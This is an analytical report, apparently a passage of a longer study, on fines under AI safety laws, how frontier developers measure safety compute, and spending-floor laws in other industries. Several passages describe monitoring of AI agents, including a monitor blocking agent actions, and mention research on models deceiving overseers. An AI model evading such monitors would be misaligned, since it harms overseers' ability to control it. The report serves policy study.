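As a company's revenue grows, a fixed fine takes a smaller share of it, and Anthropic's accounts show how quickly this can happen. Its reported revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. For the first nine months of 2026 it was $33 billion, up 1,206 per cent on the year before, according to Mint's summary of the prospectus for its share offering. The calculations that follow show only the size of possible fines and do not imply that Anthropic has broken any of these laws.

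The European maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $138 million for Anthropic, based on its 2025 turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 averaged about $5 million an hour, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 12 minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals 36 minutes, and the South Korean maximum about 15 seconds. Three per cent of a year's turnover equals 11 days of revenue.

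The maximum European fine also rises with a company's turnover. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027 based on its 2026 turnover, the maximum would be at least $990 million, counting only the first nine months of that year. That is seven times the figure based on 2025. California's maximum would still be $1 million. In 2023, when Anthropic's annual revenue was $41 million, that would have been about nine days of revenue. A fixed maximum is therefore largest, relative to revenue, for the smallest companies the penalty clause covers. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue.

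### When a fine changes a company's decision

A fine can influence a company before anyone imposes it. The simplest estimate of this effect is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the company will have to pay it. The company can compare the expected penalty with what it would save by breaking the rule.

Larkfield's framework promises a $2 million outside biology test for each new model. Managers consider skipping the test and think there is a 10 per cent chance that California would find out and win in court. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000, against a saving of $2 million. Even if the fine were certain, it would be at most half of what Larkfield saved.

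Europe's higher maximum fine can make skipping the test more expensive than running it. If Larkfield's yearly turnover is $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million, and a 10 per cent chance of paying it gives an expected penalty of $15 million. But the Commission does not have to impose the maximum. If Larkfield expects a fine of $10 million, the expected penalty falls to $1 million and the company again saves money by skipping the test. The Commission had fined no frontier developer under the Act by early December 2026, so companies have little evidence of how large a fine to expect.

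In the United States, repeated violations can greatly increase the total penalty. Suppose that in 2028, when the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois all apply, Larkfield releases five models without the promised test and saves $10 million. If each release is a separate violation, California could seek up to $5 million. New York and Illinois could each seek $13 million, with $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the other four. The total is $31 million, so Larkfield would lose money on average by breaking the promise if the chance of paying the full amount exceeded about 32 per cent. The Illinois audit could well raise the chance above that level.

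This result depends on how courts count violations. The laws do not define what counts as a separate violation, and a court might treat five releases under one decision to stop testing as a single breach. It might also apply the $3 million maximum only after an earlier judgment against the company. Five violations at $1 million each in all three states would total $15 million, and Larkfield would need to expect a 67 per cent chance of paying. But if the company's transparency reports claimed that it had carried out the tests, each report could count as a further violation for making a false statement.

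The expected penalty is also small compared with the harm these laws concern. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $10 billion for the expected penalty to match $1 billion in damage. The maximum fines in all three states are far lower. One defence of these low maximums is that the states fine companies for missing documents and broken promises, while victims can still sue for damage under other laws. Higher fines could also backfire under SB 53, because a company that faced a $100 million fine for missing its own target would have a strong reason to set a vaguer one. This objection is weaker for false statements and unreported incidents, where the duty does not depend on what the company has promised.

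### Costs beyond the fine

Court orders can cost a developer more than any penalty in these laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction. If a court ordered Larkfield to rebuild its test environment before training another model, months of delay could cost far more than $1 million. Under SB 53, a judge with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has retaliated against a whistleblower can order it to stop while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees from the company.

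The Commission can also cut off a developer's access to the European market, which may be more serious than a fine. If a fifth of Larkfield's $5 billion turnover comes from European customers, losing them for three months would cost it $250 million, $100 million more than the maximum fine, while some of its expenses continued. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of that is due by 2030, according to Mint. A developer with commitments on that scale cannot easily cut its costs when a regulator removes a product from sale.

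Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate, but it can be very expensive. The share numbers in Anthropic's prospectus and its assumed listing price of $74 imply a value above $1.2 trillion. A fall of 0.1 per cent would cost shareholders more than $1.2 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum fine. Investors might ignore a small penalty, or they might take it as a sign that the company has lost control of its models. They can react only to breaches they hear about, and all three states keep incident reports confidential.

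## What developers spend on safety, and how it is counted

It is hard to find out what a frontier AI developer spends on safety. California, New York and Illinois require a safety framework to cover ten subjects, but spending is not one of them. Outsiders therefore depend on voluntary disclosures, employee leaks and the accounts of companies that sell shares. The most detailed voluntary figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

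### Anthropic's figure for one week

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes three measures that any developer could publish: how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, how well the developer oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. For the compute measure, Anthropic estimated the share of its research and development compute that went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July.

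Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the work Anthropic counted as safety included alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers) and evaluations. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Anthropic excluded from its safety count work that advances both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous material).

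Both rules lower the estimate, so Anthropic calls it conservative. How much they lower it depends on how strictly the company applied the rule on mixed work. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, compute counted as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Under that version of the rule, a project that mainly helps safety but also makes the model somewhat more useful would count as safety work, but it would not under the version IT之家 describes.

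The company classified its own work. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like this one. It acknowledges that comparisons between developers still lack a common method and independent checks. It also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort.

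### What the 12 per cent means

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, about 12 per cent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. The Indian Express, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe it as the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12 per cent of all research and development compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went towards safety monitoring.

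The 12 per cent is very probably the safety share of AI-driven research. Accounts in English, Spanish and Chinese agree on this, and only EconoTimes differs. Ghaffary's range is also consistent with it, but the term "monitoring" is hard to reconcile with a count that covers research and evaluations but excludes compute for safety classifiers.

Safety work can make up 6 per cent of all research compute and 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven research if its share of the rest is smaller. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of research compute that week, including 60 for safety. If AI-driven research used 300 units, 12 per cent of that is 36 units of safety work. The other 24 safety units would come from the remaining 700, a share of 3.4 per cent. AI-driven research cannot have used much more than half of the total, because 12 per cent of 500 units is already 60. Large training runs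 may explain the lower share in the rest, since they use a lot of compute and count as capability work, and Anthropic may not class them as AI-driven research.

The claim that Anthropic devotes 12 per cent of its research compute to safety is therefore double the company's own estimate of 6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2023 for a third of AI research budgets, which is far more than 6 per cent, but their figure was a share of money rather than compute and included work on ethical use.

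### From a share of compute to a sum of money

Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus before the company made it public. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In it, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investments were unclear.

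Anthropic filed the public version of its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Two detailed accounts of it, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, report no figure for safety spending. The public filing may still contain one, since the main text of the draft alone ran to 261 pages. thezvi complains that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

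The filing shows that Anthropic spent a total of $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. By one estimate, at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that amount had gone to safety, safety spending would have been about $356 million, or 4 per cent of all computing costs and 2.2 per cent of the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion. The percentage can therefore be nearly three times as high depending on which total is used.

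The $356 million illustrates scale and is not an estimate of what Anthropic spent. The week Anthropic measured began on 13 July, after the half-year had ended. The two totals may also cover different activities, because "internal use" could include staff using Claude for sales or accounting rather than AI research. The cost of a unit of compute also varies. Older chips cost less to run than the newest ones, and safety researchers may get a different mix of chips from the teams that train large models.

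Even a figure for one week within the half-year could mislead, because training runs come in bursts. Suppose safety researchers at Larkfield use $1 million of computing every week. In a quiet week, the company's research computing costs $20 million, so the safety share is 5 per cent. When a large training run raises the total to $50 million, the share falls to 2 per cent, though safety spending is the same. A company that wanted to look careful could publish the figure from the quiet week. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its week for that reason, but one week's figures are not enough to rule it out. Anthropic says it will publish its measures regularly, which would help if it fixed the dates in advance or reported averages.

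### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of ensuring that AI much more capable than people does what they intend. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

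Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company.

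The change of wording matters because a company does many kinds of safety work besides superalignment research. If pre-release tests, chatbot filters and agent monitoring all count, OpenAI could reach 20 per cent without giving long-term researchers any more than they had in 2023.

The original promise also covered only compute the company had already secured, so its share of total capacity would shrink as the company acquired more. For example, a company that had 10,000 chips when it promised a fifth of them to safety, and owned 200,000 three years later, would keep its promise by providing 2,000 chips, or 1 per cent of its capacity. The company also did not specify how outsiders could check whether it kept the promise. California's SB 53, which makes such a promise enforceable if a large developer puts it in its safety framework, took effect two and a half years after the promise was made.

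OpenAI's safety staff have continued to leave. In a New Yorker profile described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explained the departures by saying his "vibes" do not fit much of traditional AI safety work. The Decoder adds that OpenAI has disbanded safety-focused teams.

How OpenAI distributes compute helps explain why a pledge can fail without anyone formally withdrawing it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten current and former employees, reports that researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to test an idea. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term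 work and said that foundational research still took most of its compute and investment. His statement doesn't show what share went to safety, because foundational research can make models more capable as well as safer.

Chen reportedly gave a more relevant figure to MIT Technology Review in September 2026, saying that 5 to 10 per cent of compute had moved towards safety. A search did not find the interview, so the figure is unconfirmed. If he did say this, the total share would also include any compute OpenAI was already using for safety.

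OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work being monitored (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the company's 20 per cent pledge. If a training run takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of 120 units, or about 17 per cent. If the company monitors only a tenth of its work this closely, monitoring adds 2 per cent to its total compute use. The 20 per cent figure therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic, whose figure is 6 per cent.

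### What outside estimates can show

Independent researchers can now estimate fairly well how much compute developers use in total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence group and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Safety work could fall under any of these three headings, so the estimates cannot show how much Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI spends on it.

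Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports, which implied that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion was about 7 per cent below the $7.33 billion in computing costs that Anthropic later reported in its draft prospectus.

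None of the three breakdowns has a category for safety. MiniMax and Z.ai may still spend money on it, since a Chinese company needs staff and computing to pass the filing tests before it can offer a public chatbot. But ordinary accounts record what a company buys, such as chips and labour, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company used its chips to train a model or to test it.

### Money, staff or compute

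How much a company spends on safety depends on the unit of measurement and on what counts as safety work, so even complete accounts would not settle the figure. Suppose Larkfield has a yearly research budget of $2 billion, with $1.5 billion for computing and $500 million for staff, divided as follows.

| Work | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Research into how models reach their answers | $20 million | $40 million |
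| Tests for dangerous abilities | $25 million | $15 million |
| Monitoring Larkfield's own AI agents | $60 million | $5 million |
| Training models to follow instructions more reliably | $90 million | $30 million |
| All other research | $1,305 million | $410 million |

If Larkfield counts only the research in the top row and the tests, safety accounts for 3 per cent of computing, 11 per cent of staff costs and 5 per cent of the whole budget. If it also counts monitoring and training on instructions, safety accounts for 13 per cent of computing, 18 per cent of staff costs and just over 14 per cent of the budget. Larkfield could therefore accurately report a share as low as 3 per cent or as high as 18 per cent, depending on which work it counts and which total it uses.

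Compute is an attractive measure of safety spending because companies already record who uses it, but it understates work that depends on people. Anthropic makes this point, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher who spends a month on an argument about how a model might deceive its overseers uses almost no compute. Staff time is also hard to count, because one engineer may test a model for dangerous abilities on Monday and improve its programming skills for the rest of the week. Someone has to divide her salary between safety and other work, and she may not remember her hours accurately.

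The measures can diverge widely for large-scale monitoring, which needs a lot of computing but so little human attention that it would hardly show up in a count of safety staff. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took place. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

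Monitoring can reasonably count as safety spending, because it can stop an agent before the agent breaks into someone else's system. But monitoring protects against the models a company has now, while research may reveal why models misbehave or produce a safeguard that works on later models. Monitoring costs also tend to grow as a company runs more agents, so if the company doubled the number of its agents and cut its interpretability team in half, its combined spending on monitoring and research could still rise.

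Some costs fit into neither category. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. If Larkfield held back a model for six weeks and lost $10 million in sales each week, the delay would cost $60 million. That is more than the $45 million it spends on computing for safety research and tests, but the delay would appear in its accounts only as lower revenue.

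### Safety work that improves the product

Spending is hardest to classify when it makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The method also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Similarly, making an assistant ignore malicious instructions hidden in an email improves both its safety and its value to customers.

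Companies judged by their safety spending have a reason to call such work safety. Larkfield could raise its reported safety total from $100 million to $220 million just by reclassifying its $120 million of instruction training. A strict rule like Anthropic's prevents this, but it leaves out work that may greatly reduce risk.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw the same boundary by defining capability work, so that companies or a law could limit the compute that goes to it. For the definition to be workable, restricting the activities it lists must substantially slow AI progress, the definition must hold up when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it.

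The simplest acceptable definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety. They consider the boundary too fuzzy for their definition to identify exactly which activities make models more capable. When in doubt, they would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up progress. If "narrow safety activities" proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the exemption for them.

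Their preference for erring in one direction also suits a measure of safety spending, because in both cases a company gains by describing capability work as safety. Other parts of their approach are poorly suited to measuring safety spending. They can ignore activities that use little compute because these barely affect a limit on compute, but some valuable safety research uses little compute. A count of safety spending also needs a separate category for safety, which a limit on capability work can do without.

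A strict definition also works only if every developer uses it. Suppose Larkfield counts $100 million under Anthropic's rule, while a rival with the same budget counts all mixed work and reports $250 million. Investors and journalists would probably think the rival takes safety more seriously, even if it does less of the research that Larkfield counted. Larkfield's managers would then have a good reason to loosen their definition the next year.

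## How laws in other industries set minimum safety spending

No law defines safety spending for AI developers, so they can choose their own definitions. Some older industries have such laws. China sets a legal minimum that companies in 12 hazardous industries must set aside for safety, and South Korea sets one that construction clients must include in their contracts.

A spending floor needs a base (the quantity used to calculate the minimum) and a rate. It also needs a list of eligible expenses, separate accounts, someone to check them, and a rule for unspent money. For example, a floor for ferry companies might be 2 per cent of ticket revenue. Lifeboats would count towards it but new seats would not. The company would record its purchases in a separate account, an inspector would compare the account with the receipts, and any unspent money would be refunded to passengers.

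### China's safety funds

China's Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Emergency Management set minimum safety spending in the *Measures for the Management of Enterprise Safety Production Funds*, which took effect when issued on 21 November 2022 and replaced a 2012 version. The duty to set aside these funds comes from Article 23 of the Work Safety Law. The base and rate used to calculate the minimum vary by industry, as these examples show.

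| Industry | Base | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | Coal mined that month | 5 yuan a tonne for opencast mines, up to 50 yuan for underground mines prone to gas outbursts or rock bursts |
| Construction | Value of the building and installation work | 1.5 per cent for roads, 3 per cent for housing and railways, 3.5 per cent for mines |
| Transport | Previous year's revenue | 1 per cent for ordinary freight, 1.5 per cent for passengers and dangerous goods |
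| Production and storage of dangerous goods | Previous year's revenue | 4.5 per cent on the lowest band, falling to 0.2 per cent on the highest |

A coal company pays more for each tonne it takes from a riskier mine. If a mine has several hazards, the company pays the highest rate that applies.

Suppose Hongyan, an invented chemical company, had revenue of 2 billion yuan last year. The rate falls in steps as revenue rises, and each rate applies only to the revenue within its band.

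| Part of last year's revenue | Rate | Amount to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million yuan | 4.5 per cent | 450,000 yuan |
| From 10 million to 100 million | 2.25 per cent | 2,025,000 yuan |
| From 100 million to 1 billion | 0.55 per cent | 4,950,000 yuan |
| From 1 billion to 2 billion | 0.2 per cent | 2,000,000 yuan |
| Total | 0.47 per cent of revenue | 9,425,000 yuan |

Hongyan must therefore set aside about 9.4 million yuan ($1.3 million) this year, or roughly 785,000 yuan a month. A company with revenue of only 10 million yuan would set aside 4.5 per cent of it, almost ten times Hongyan's share. The higher share may be reasonable if a small plant needs much of the same basic equipment as a large one.

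Revenue is easy to look up, but it can change without any change in the danger. A lithium producer listed in Shenzhen has copied the same rates into its internal *Financial Management Measures for Safety Production Funds* (2023). If the price of lithium doubled and raised such a company's revenue from 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, the company would have to set aside another 2 million yuan, even if it produced no more than before.

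### How much of the Chinese money a company must spend

Setting money aside is mainly an accounting step. Hongyan records the amount as a cost, tracks it separately and keeps an invoice or other proof for each purchase. The money stays with the company, and the Measures generally forbid outside bodies from collecting or managing it.

Suppose Hongyan spends only 5 million yuan on eligible items this year, which is 53 per cent of the required amount. A company that spends less than 60 per cent must explain why in writing to the local safety regulator by the end of the following April, after its board or shareholders have considered the explanation. The unspent 4.4 million yuan carries over to the next year. If Hongyan spent 6 million yuan, or 64 per cent, it would not have to explain the shortfall.

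Once the balance reaches three times the amount due for the previous year, the company stops setting money aside until the balance falls below that level. If Hongyan's revenue stayed the same and it spent 5 million yuan every year, it would reach this limit in the seventh year, with about 28 million yuan unspent. China's rule is therefore much stricter about how much a company reserves than about when it spends the money. If Hongyan spends more than the fund holds, it records the difference as an additional contribution at the end of the year.

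Safety and finance officials can inspect a company's accounts, order it to correct breaches, and punish it under the Work Safety Law and the Accounting Law. The duty therefore meets the four tests of a binding obligation. To track spending nationwide, the research centre of the Ministry of Emergency Management (应急管理部研究中心) worked with a software company to develop a system for businesses to report how much they set aside and use.

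The Measures treat construction differently because the client provides the money. A contractor must list the safety cost separately in its bid and may not cut it to win the contract. The client must pay at least half of it within a month of the start of work. The contractor must return whatever remains after the final accounts, whereas a chemical company keeps its unspent safety money for later.

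### South Korea's safety allowance for construction

South Korea has used a similar arrangement since 1988. Under Article 72 of its Occupational Safety and Health Act, construction contracts must include money for workers' safety and health. According to Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of Construction Safety and Health Management Expense Usage*, the client pays this allowance to the contractor, and it is usually 2 or 3 per cent of the construction cost.

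If a client commissions an office block for 20 billion won and the allowance is 2.5 per cent, the contractor receives 500 million won for safety. The allowance protects careful contractors from rivals who would underbid them by leaving out guardrails. The client bears the cost at first but may pass it on to whoever buys or rents the offices.

The exact rate depends on the type and size of the project. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2010), in *The Current Status and Problem Analysis of the Occupational Safety and Health Expenses in Construction*, described a table with five types of work and three size bands. They reported criticism that the size bands had not changed since 1988 despite a considerable rise in construction costs, and that some types combined very different projects. The government revised the rates in 2024 and 2025. *Operational Status of OSH Management Costs and an Assessment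 of the Revised Costing Standards* uses data from 144 public housing corporation sites to assess how far these revisions ease a shortage of safety money in civil engineering.

According to a 2003 reply in *산업안전 Q&A*, an industrial safety column, the client could reduce the contract price or demand repayment if the contractor misused the safety allowance or didn't spend it. This gives the client a financial reason to check the accounts, and the contractor a reason to spend the whole allowance before the project ends, even if the last purchases aren't useful.

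The fines were small by comparison. The Safety Technology (2005), a trade magazine, lists a maximum fine of 10 million won (about $7,000 at current exchange rates) for a contractor that diverted the whole allowance, and 2 million won for one that diverted less than a quarter. For the office block, the highest fine would have been 2 per cent of the 500 million won allowance, so the client's right to recover the money was a much greater deterrent. The magazine also lists penalties for contractors whose safety spending fell behind the progress of the work, which makes sense because safety nets can't protect workers if they arrive after the roof is finished.

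### What counts as safety spending

Korea at first listed the items that contractors could buy with the allowance. Lee and colleagues found that contractors worried about buying useful items that were not on the list, so they kept asking the ministry for permission, which took up officials' time. In 2012, according to the trade magazine 설비건설 (2012), the government instead defined eight categories of eligible spending and listed the items that did not qualify, so contractors could buy anything else that fitted a category.

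The rule's purpose still keeps some real safety measures from counting towards the minimum. In 2004 a builder whose site had a public road running through it asked whether the allowance could pay for a safe walkway and people to direct traffic. The route was used mainly by local residents and students, but also by the builder's own workers. The reply in The Safety Technology's *산업안전 Q&A* was no, because the allowance exists to prevent accidents among workers.

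In June 2022 the government added smart safety equipment to the list of allowed purchases. *Standardization of Safety Management Cost Allocation and Regulatory Flexibility* (2025) found, through interviews and site visits, that the criteria for such equipment were still unclear. A contractor that wants to avoid a dispute may therefore choose a familiar item over a newer one that works better.

China's list is broad, covering protective equipment, emergency drills, safety training, inspections, rewards for workers who report hazards, and "other expenditure directly related to safety production". The last item lets companies pay for measures the ministries did not foresee, but it also makes it easier to relabel ordinary costs as safety spending. Coal companies may count mechanisation and mining robots, which can remove people from dangerous tunnels but can also raise output, so companies may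 use the fund to buy machines they would have bought anyway.

Relabelling is harder because companies cannot count the safety equipment that the law already requires them to build into a new plant, or the wages of their own staff. However, they must give priority to spending that brings them up to legal safety standards or corrects faults that inspectors have found. A company with many faults could therefore spend its whole fund on repairs that the law already required, and the floor would help it budget for safety without adding any new protection.

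South Korea, unlike China, counts safety managers' wages as safety spending. In *Analysis and Survey on Occupational Safety and Health Management Expenses*, Kang, Oh and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,579 questionnaires and found that these wages took 25 to 52 per cent of safety spending, depending on the project. Safety facilities took 22 to 40 per cent and personal protective equipment 10 to 25 per cent. Under the Chinese rule, a Korean builder might lose as much as half of its eligible spending while doing the same safety work.

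The base and most rates do not depend on such choices, because an accountant can find a company's revenue or the value of a contract without knowing what prevents accidents. The rest of a spending floor needs an agreed list of safety measures, because an inspector must know what qualifies to reject an expense or work out how much money remains unspent. The higher rates for dangerous coal mines also depend on an agreed way to rank the danger, which Chinese mining rules provide. Builders and mining companies can draw on long experience of falls and explosions, but even with a good list, an inspector cannot tell from a receipt for a harness whether anyone wore it.

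### Security budgets in Korean finance

South Korea also tried fixed shares for computer security at financial companies. A 2011 regulation, known as the 5-5-7 rule, set three targets: at least 5 per cent of employees in IT, at least 5 per cent of IT staff in security, and at least 7 per cent of the IT budget for security. A company that missed a target had to publish its reasons and the likely effect on customers. Companies therefore had to comply or explain, which is a weaker requirement than a strict minimum.

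A company could also raise its percentage without spending more on security, by cutting the rest of its IT budget. If it spent 6 million won of a 100 million won IT budget on security, it missed the 7 per cent target, but it could pass by cutting the total to 85 million won and leaving security spending unchanged. The rule expired at the start of 2020 under a sunset clause. By then, regulators had been moving away from detailed rules and towards holding companies responsible for their own security decisions.

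### The medical loss ratio in American health insurance

American health insurers face a firmer rule, although it is meant to give customers value for money rather than prevent accidents. Since 2011, they have had to spend at least 80 per cent of premium income on medical care and improving its quality, or 85 per cent for plans sold to large employers. This share is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must pay the difference to its customers as a rebate.

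Suppose an insurer that sells plans to individuals receives $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees. It spends $76 million on medical claims and $1 million on programmes that help patients manage diabetes. Its ratio is 77 per cent, so it owes $3 million in rebates. The real calculation normally uses three years of results, but the effect is the same. Unlike Hongyan, an insurer cannot keep the money it fails to spend.

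The rebate also gives insurers a reason to relabel their costs. If the insurer in the example could count $3 million of office rent as quality improvement, it would owe nothing. Federal rules therefore define which activities improve quality, exclude most administrative costs, and require insurers to file yearly reports that officials can examine. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services tightened these rules because some insurers had counted general overhead as quality improvement, while others had raised their ratios by paying doctors and hospitals bonuses unrelated to quality of care. Insurers may now count only costs directly related to quality improvement, and only bonuses linked to measurable clinical or quality standards.

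### Evidence on whether spending floors work

Korean researchers have credited the construction allowance with reducing accidents, but much of the evidence is opinion. Jeong, Lee and Kim (2010), in *The Effect of Occupational Safety and Health Expenses on Safety Accident Prevention in Construction*, asked respondents how much the allowance helped to prevent accidents, and the average answer was 4.39 out of 5. People who work with a safety budget may know its effects well, but they also have reasons to defend it. Better machinery, training or enforcement could also have reduced accidents since 1988.

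The Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency reported in 2021 that the accident rate was 15 per cent below average at workplaces where clients had contributed more to the safety budget and strengthened their site inspections. The effect of the money can't be separated from that of the inspections in this figure. These clients may also have chosen contractors more carefully.

Other research suggests that companies often spend the allowance badly. *A Model to Predict Occupational Safety and Health Management Expenses in Construction* concludes that unclear criteria lead contractors to use it "nominally", to satisfy the contract rather than to train and protect workers. *Towards Effective Safety Cost Budgeting for Apartment Construction* reports that spending did not follow the risk of accidents, and that contractors spent much of the money near the beginning or end of a project. They may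 spend early because they need to buy equipment, but a rush at the end would be expected if they have to return unspent money to the client.

There is less evidence that spending stops at the legal minimum. Kang and colleagues found that contractors spent 126 per cent of the required amount on heavy construction and 133 per cent on projects lasting four years or more. In general construction, the figure ranged from 98 to 116 per cent. Most of these contractors reported spending more than the law required. The legal minimum may have made little difference on those projects, because the contractors needed to spend more anyway. *Occupational Safety and Health Management Expenses for Large-scale Construction Projects in Korea* (Park, Kim and Cheon, 2025) also examines a gap between the fixed rates and actual conditions on large sites.

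The best evidence on how companies respond to a required spending share comes from the American health insurance rule. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers that were below the new minimum with those that already met it. Medical claims rose by 7 per cent in the individual market and 2 per cent in the group market, while premiums did not fall. Insurers raised the share of premiums that went to care largely by paying out more in claims, but higher medical bills can raise claims without making patients healthier.

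## Proposals for a minimum safety share in AI, and how they would be checked

In the best-known call for a minimum safety share in AI, Bengio and colleagues asked companies and funders in 2023 to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. The researchers did want laws on other matters. Insurance Journal quotes their demand that governments make companies liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms from frontier models. Liability may lead a company to spend more on safety, but the company still decides how much.

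For Larkfield, the invented developer with a research budget of $2 billion, a third would be $667 million. By its broadest count, which includes monitoring and training models to follow instructions, it spends $285 million on safety work, so it would have to more than double that amount. It could close part of the gap by adding work on bias or copyright, since the appeal also covered ethical use.

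More recent proposals set the minimum as a share of compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

### A quarter of all compute

The most detailed plan for a floor comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research, which means deliberately delaying the point at which AI reaches a given level of ability. A week later, in August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the government set two minimums for each frontier developer:

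- at least 70 per cent of its compute would run finished models for outside customers;
- at least 25 per cent would go to safety research whose results the company publishes, or to outside safety nonprofits as a donation.

At most 5 per cent would remain for capability research. If Larkfield had 100,000 identical chips, it would use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving up to 5,000 for making its models more capable.

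These percentages are shares of all a company's compute, whereas Anthropic's estimate of 6 per cent for safety is a share of its research and development compute only. Of Larkfield's 30,000 chips that don't serve customers, 83 per cent would be used for safety work. The plan is therefore far more demanding than comparing 25 per cent with 6 per cent suggests, and also more demanding than devoting a third of the research budget to safety.

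The minimum for customers lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. But a company could get around this minimum through its customers. Larkfield, for example, might sell computing time to a friendly firm, which uses Larkfield's model to produce training data and sells it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

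The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent. The group chose a figure low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work, and only then raise the share to 25 per cent. The group wants to pilot a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent soon, and to apply the full restrictions by the time AI can replace all of a company's human programmers. Its members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. Some members would impose the full restrictions immediately, while others expect little or no benefit from doing so.

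The group would ideally regulate risk, and considers compute shares a substitute. Under its preferred system, outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But assessors would have to put a number on a danger that nobody has measured, and companies would press them for low estimates. A hostile government could also influence the assessors to punish a particular company. A compute share applies equally to every developer, and a false chip count is easier to expose than a biased risk estimate.

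### Publication instead of a definition of safety

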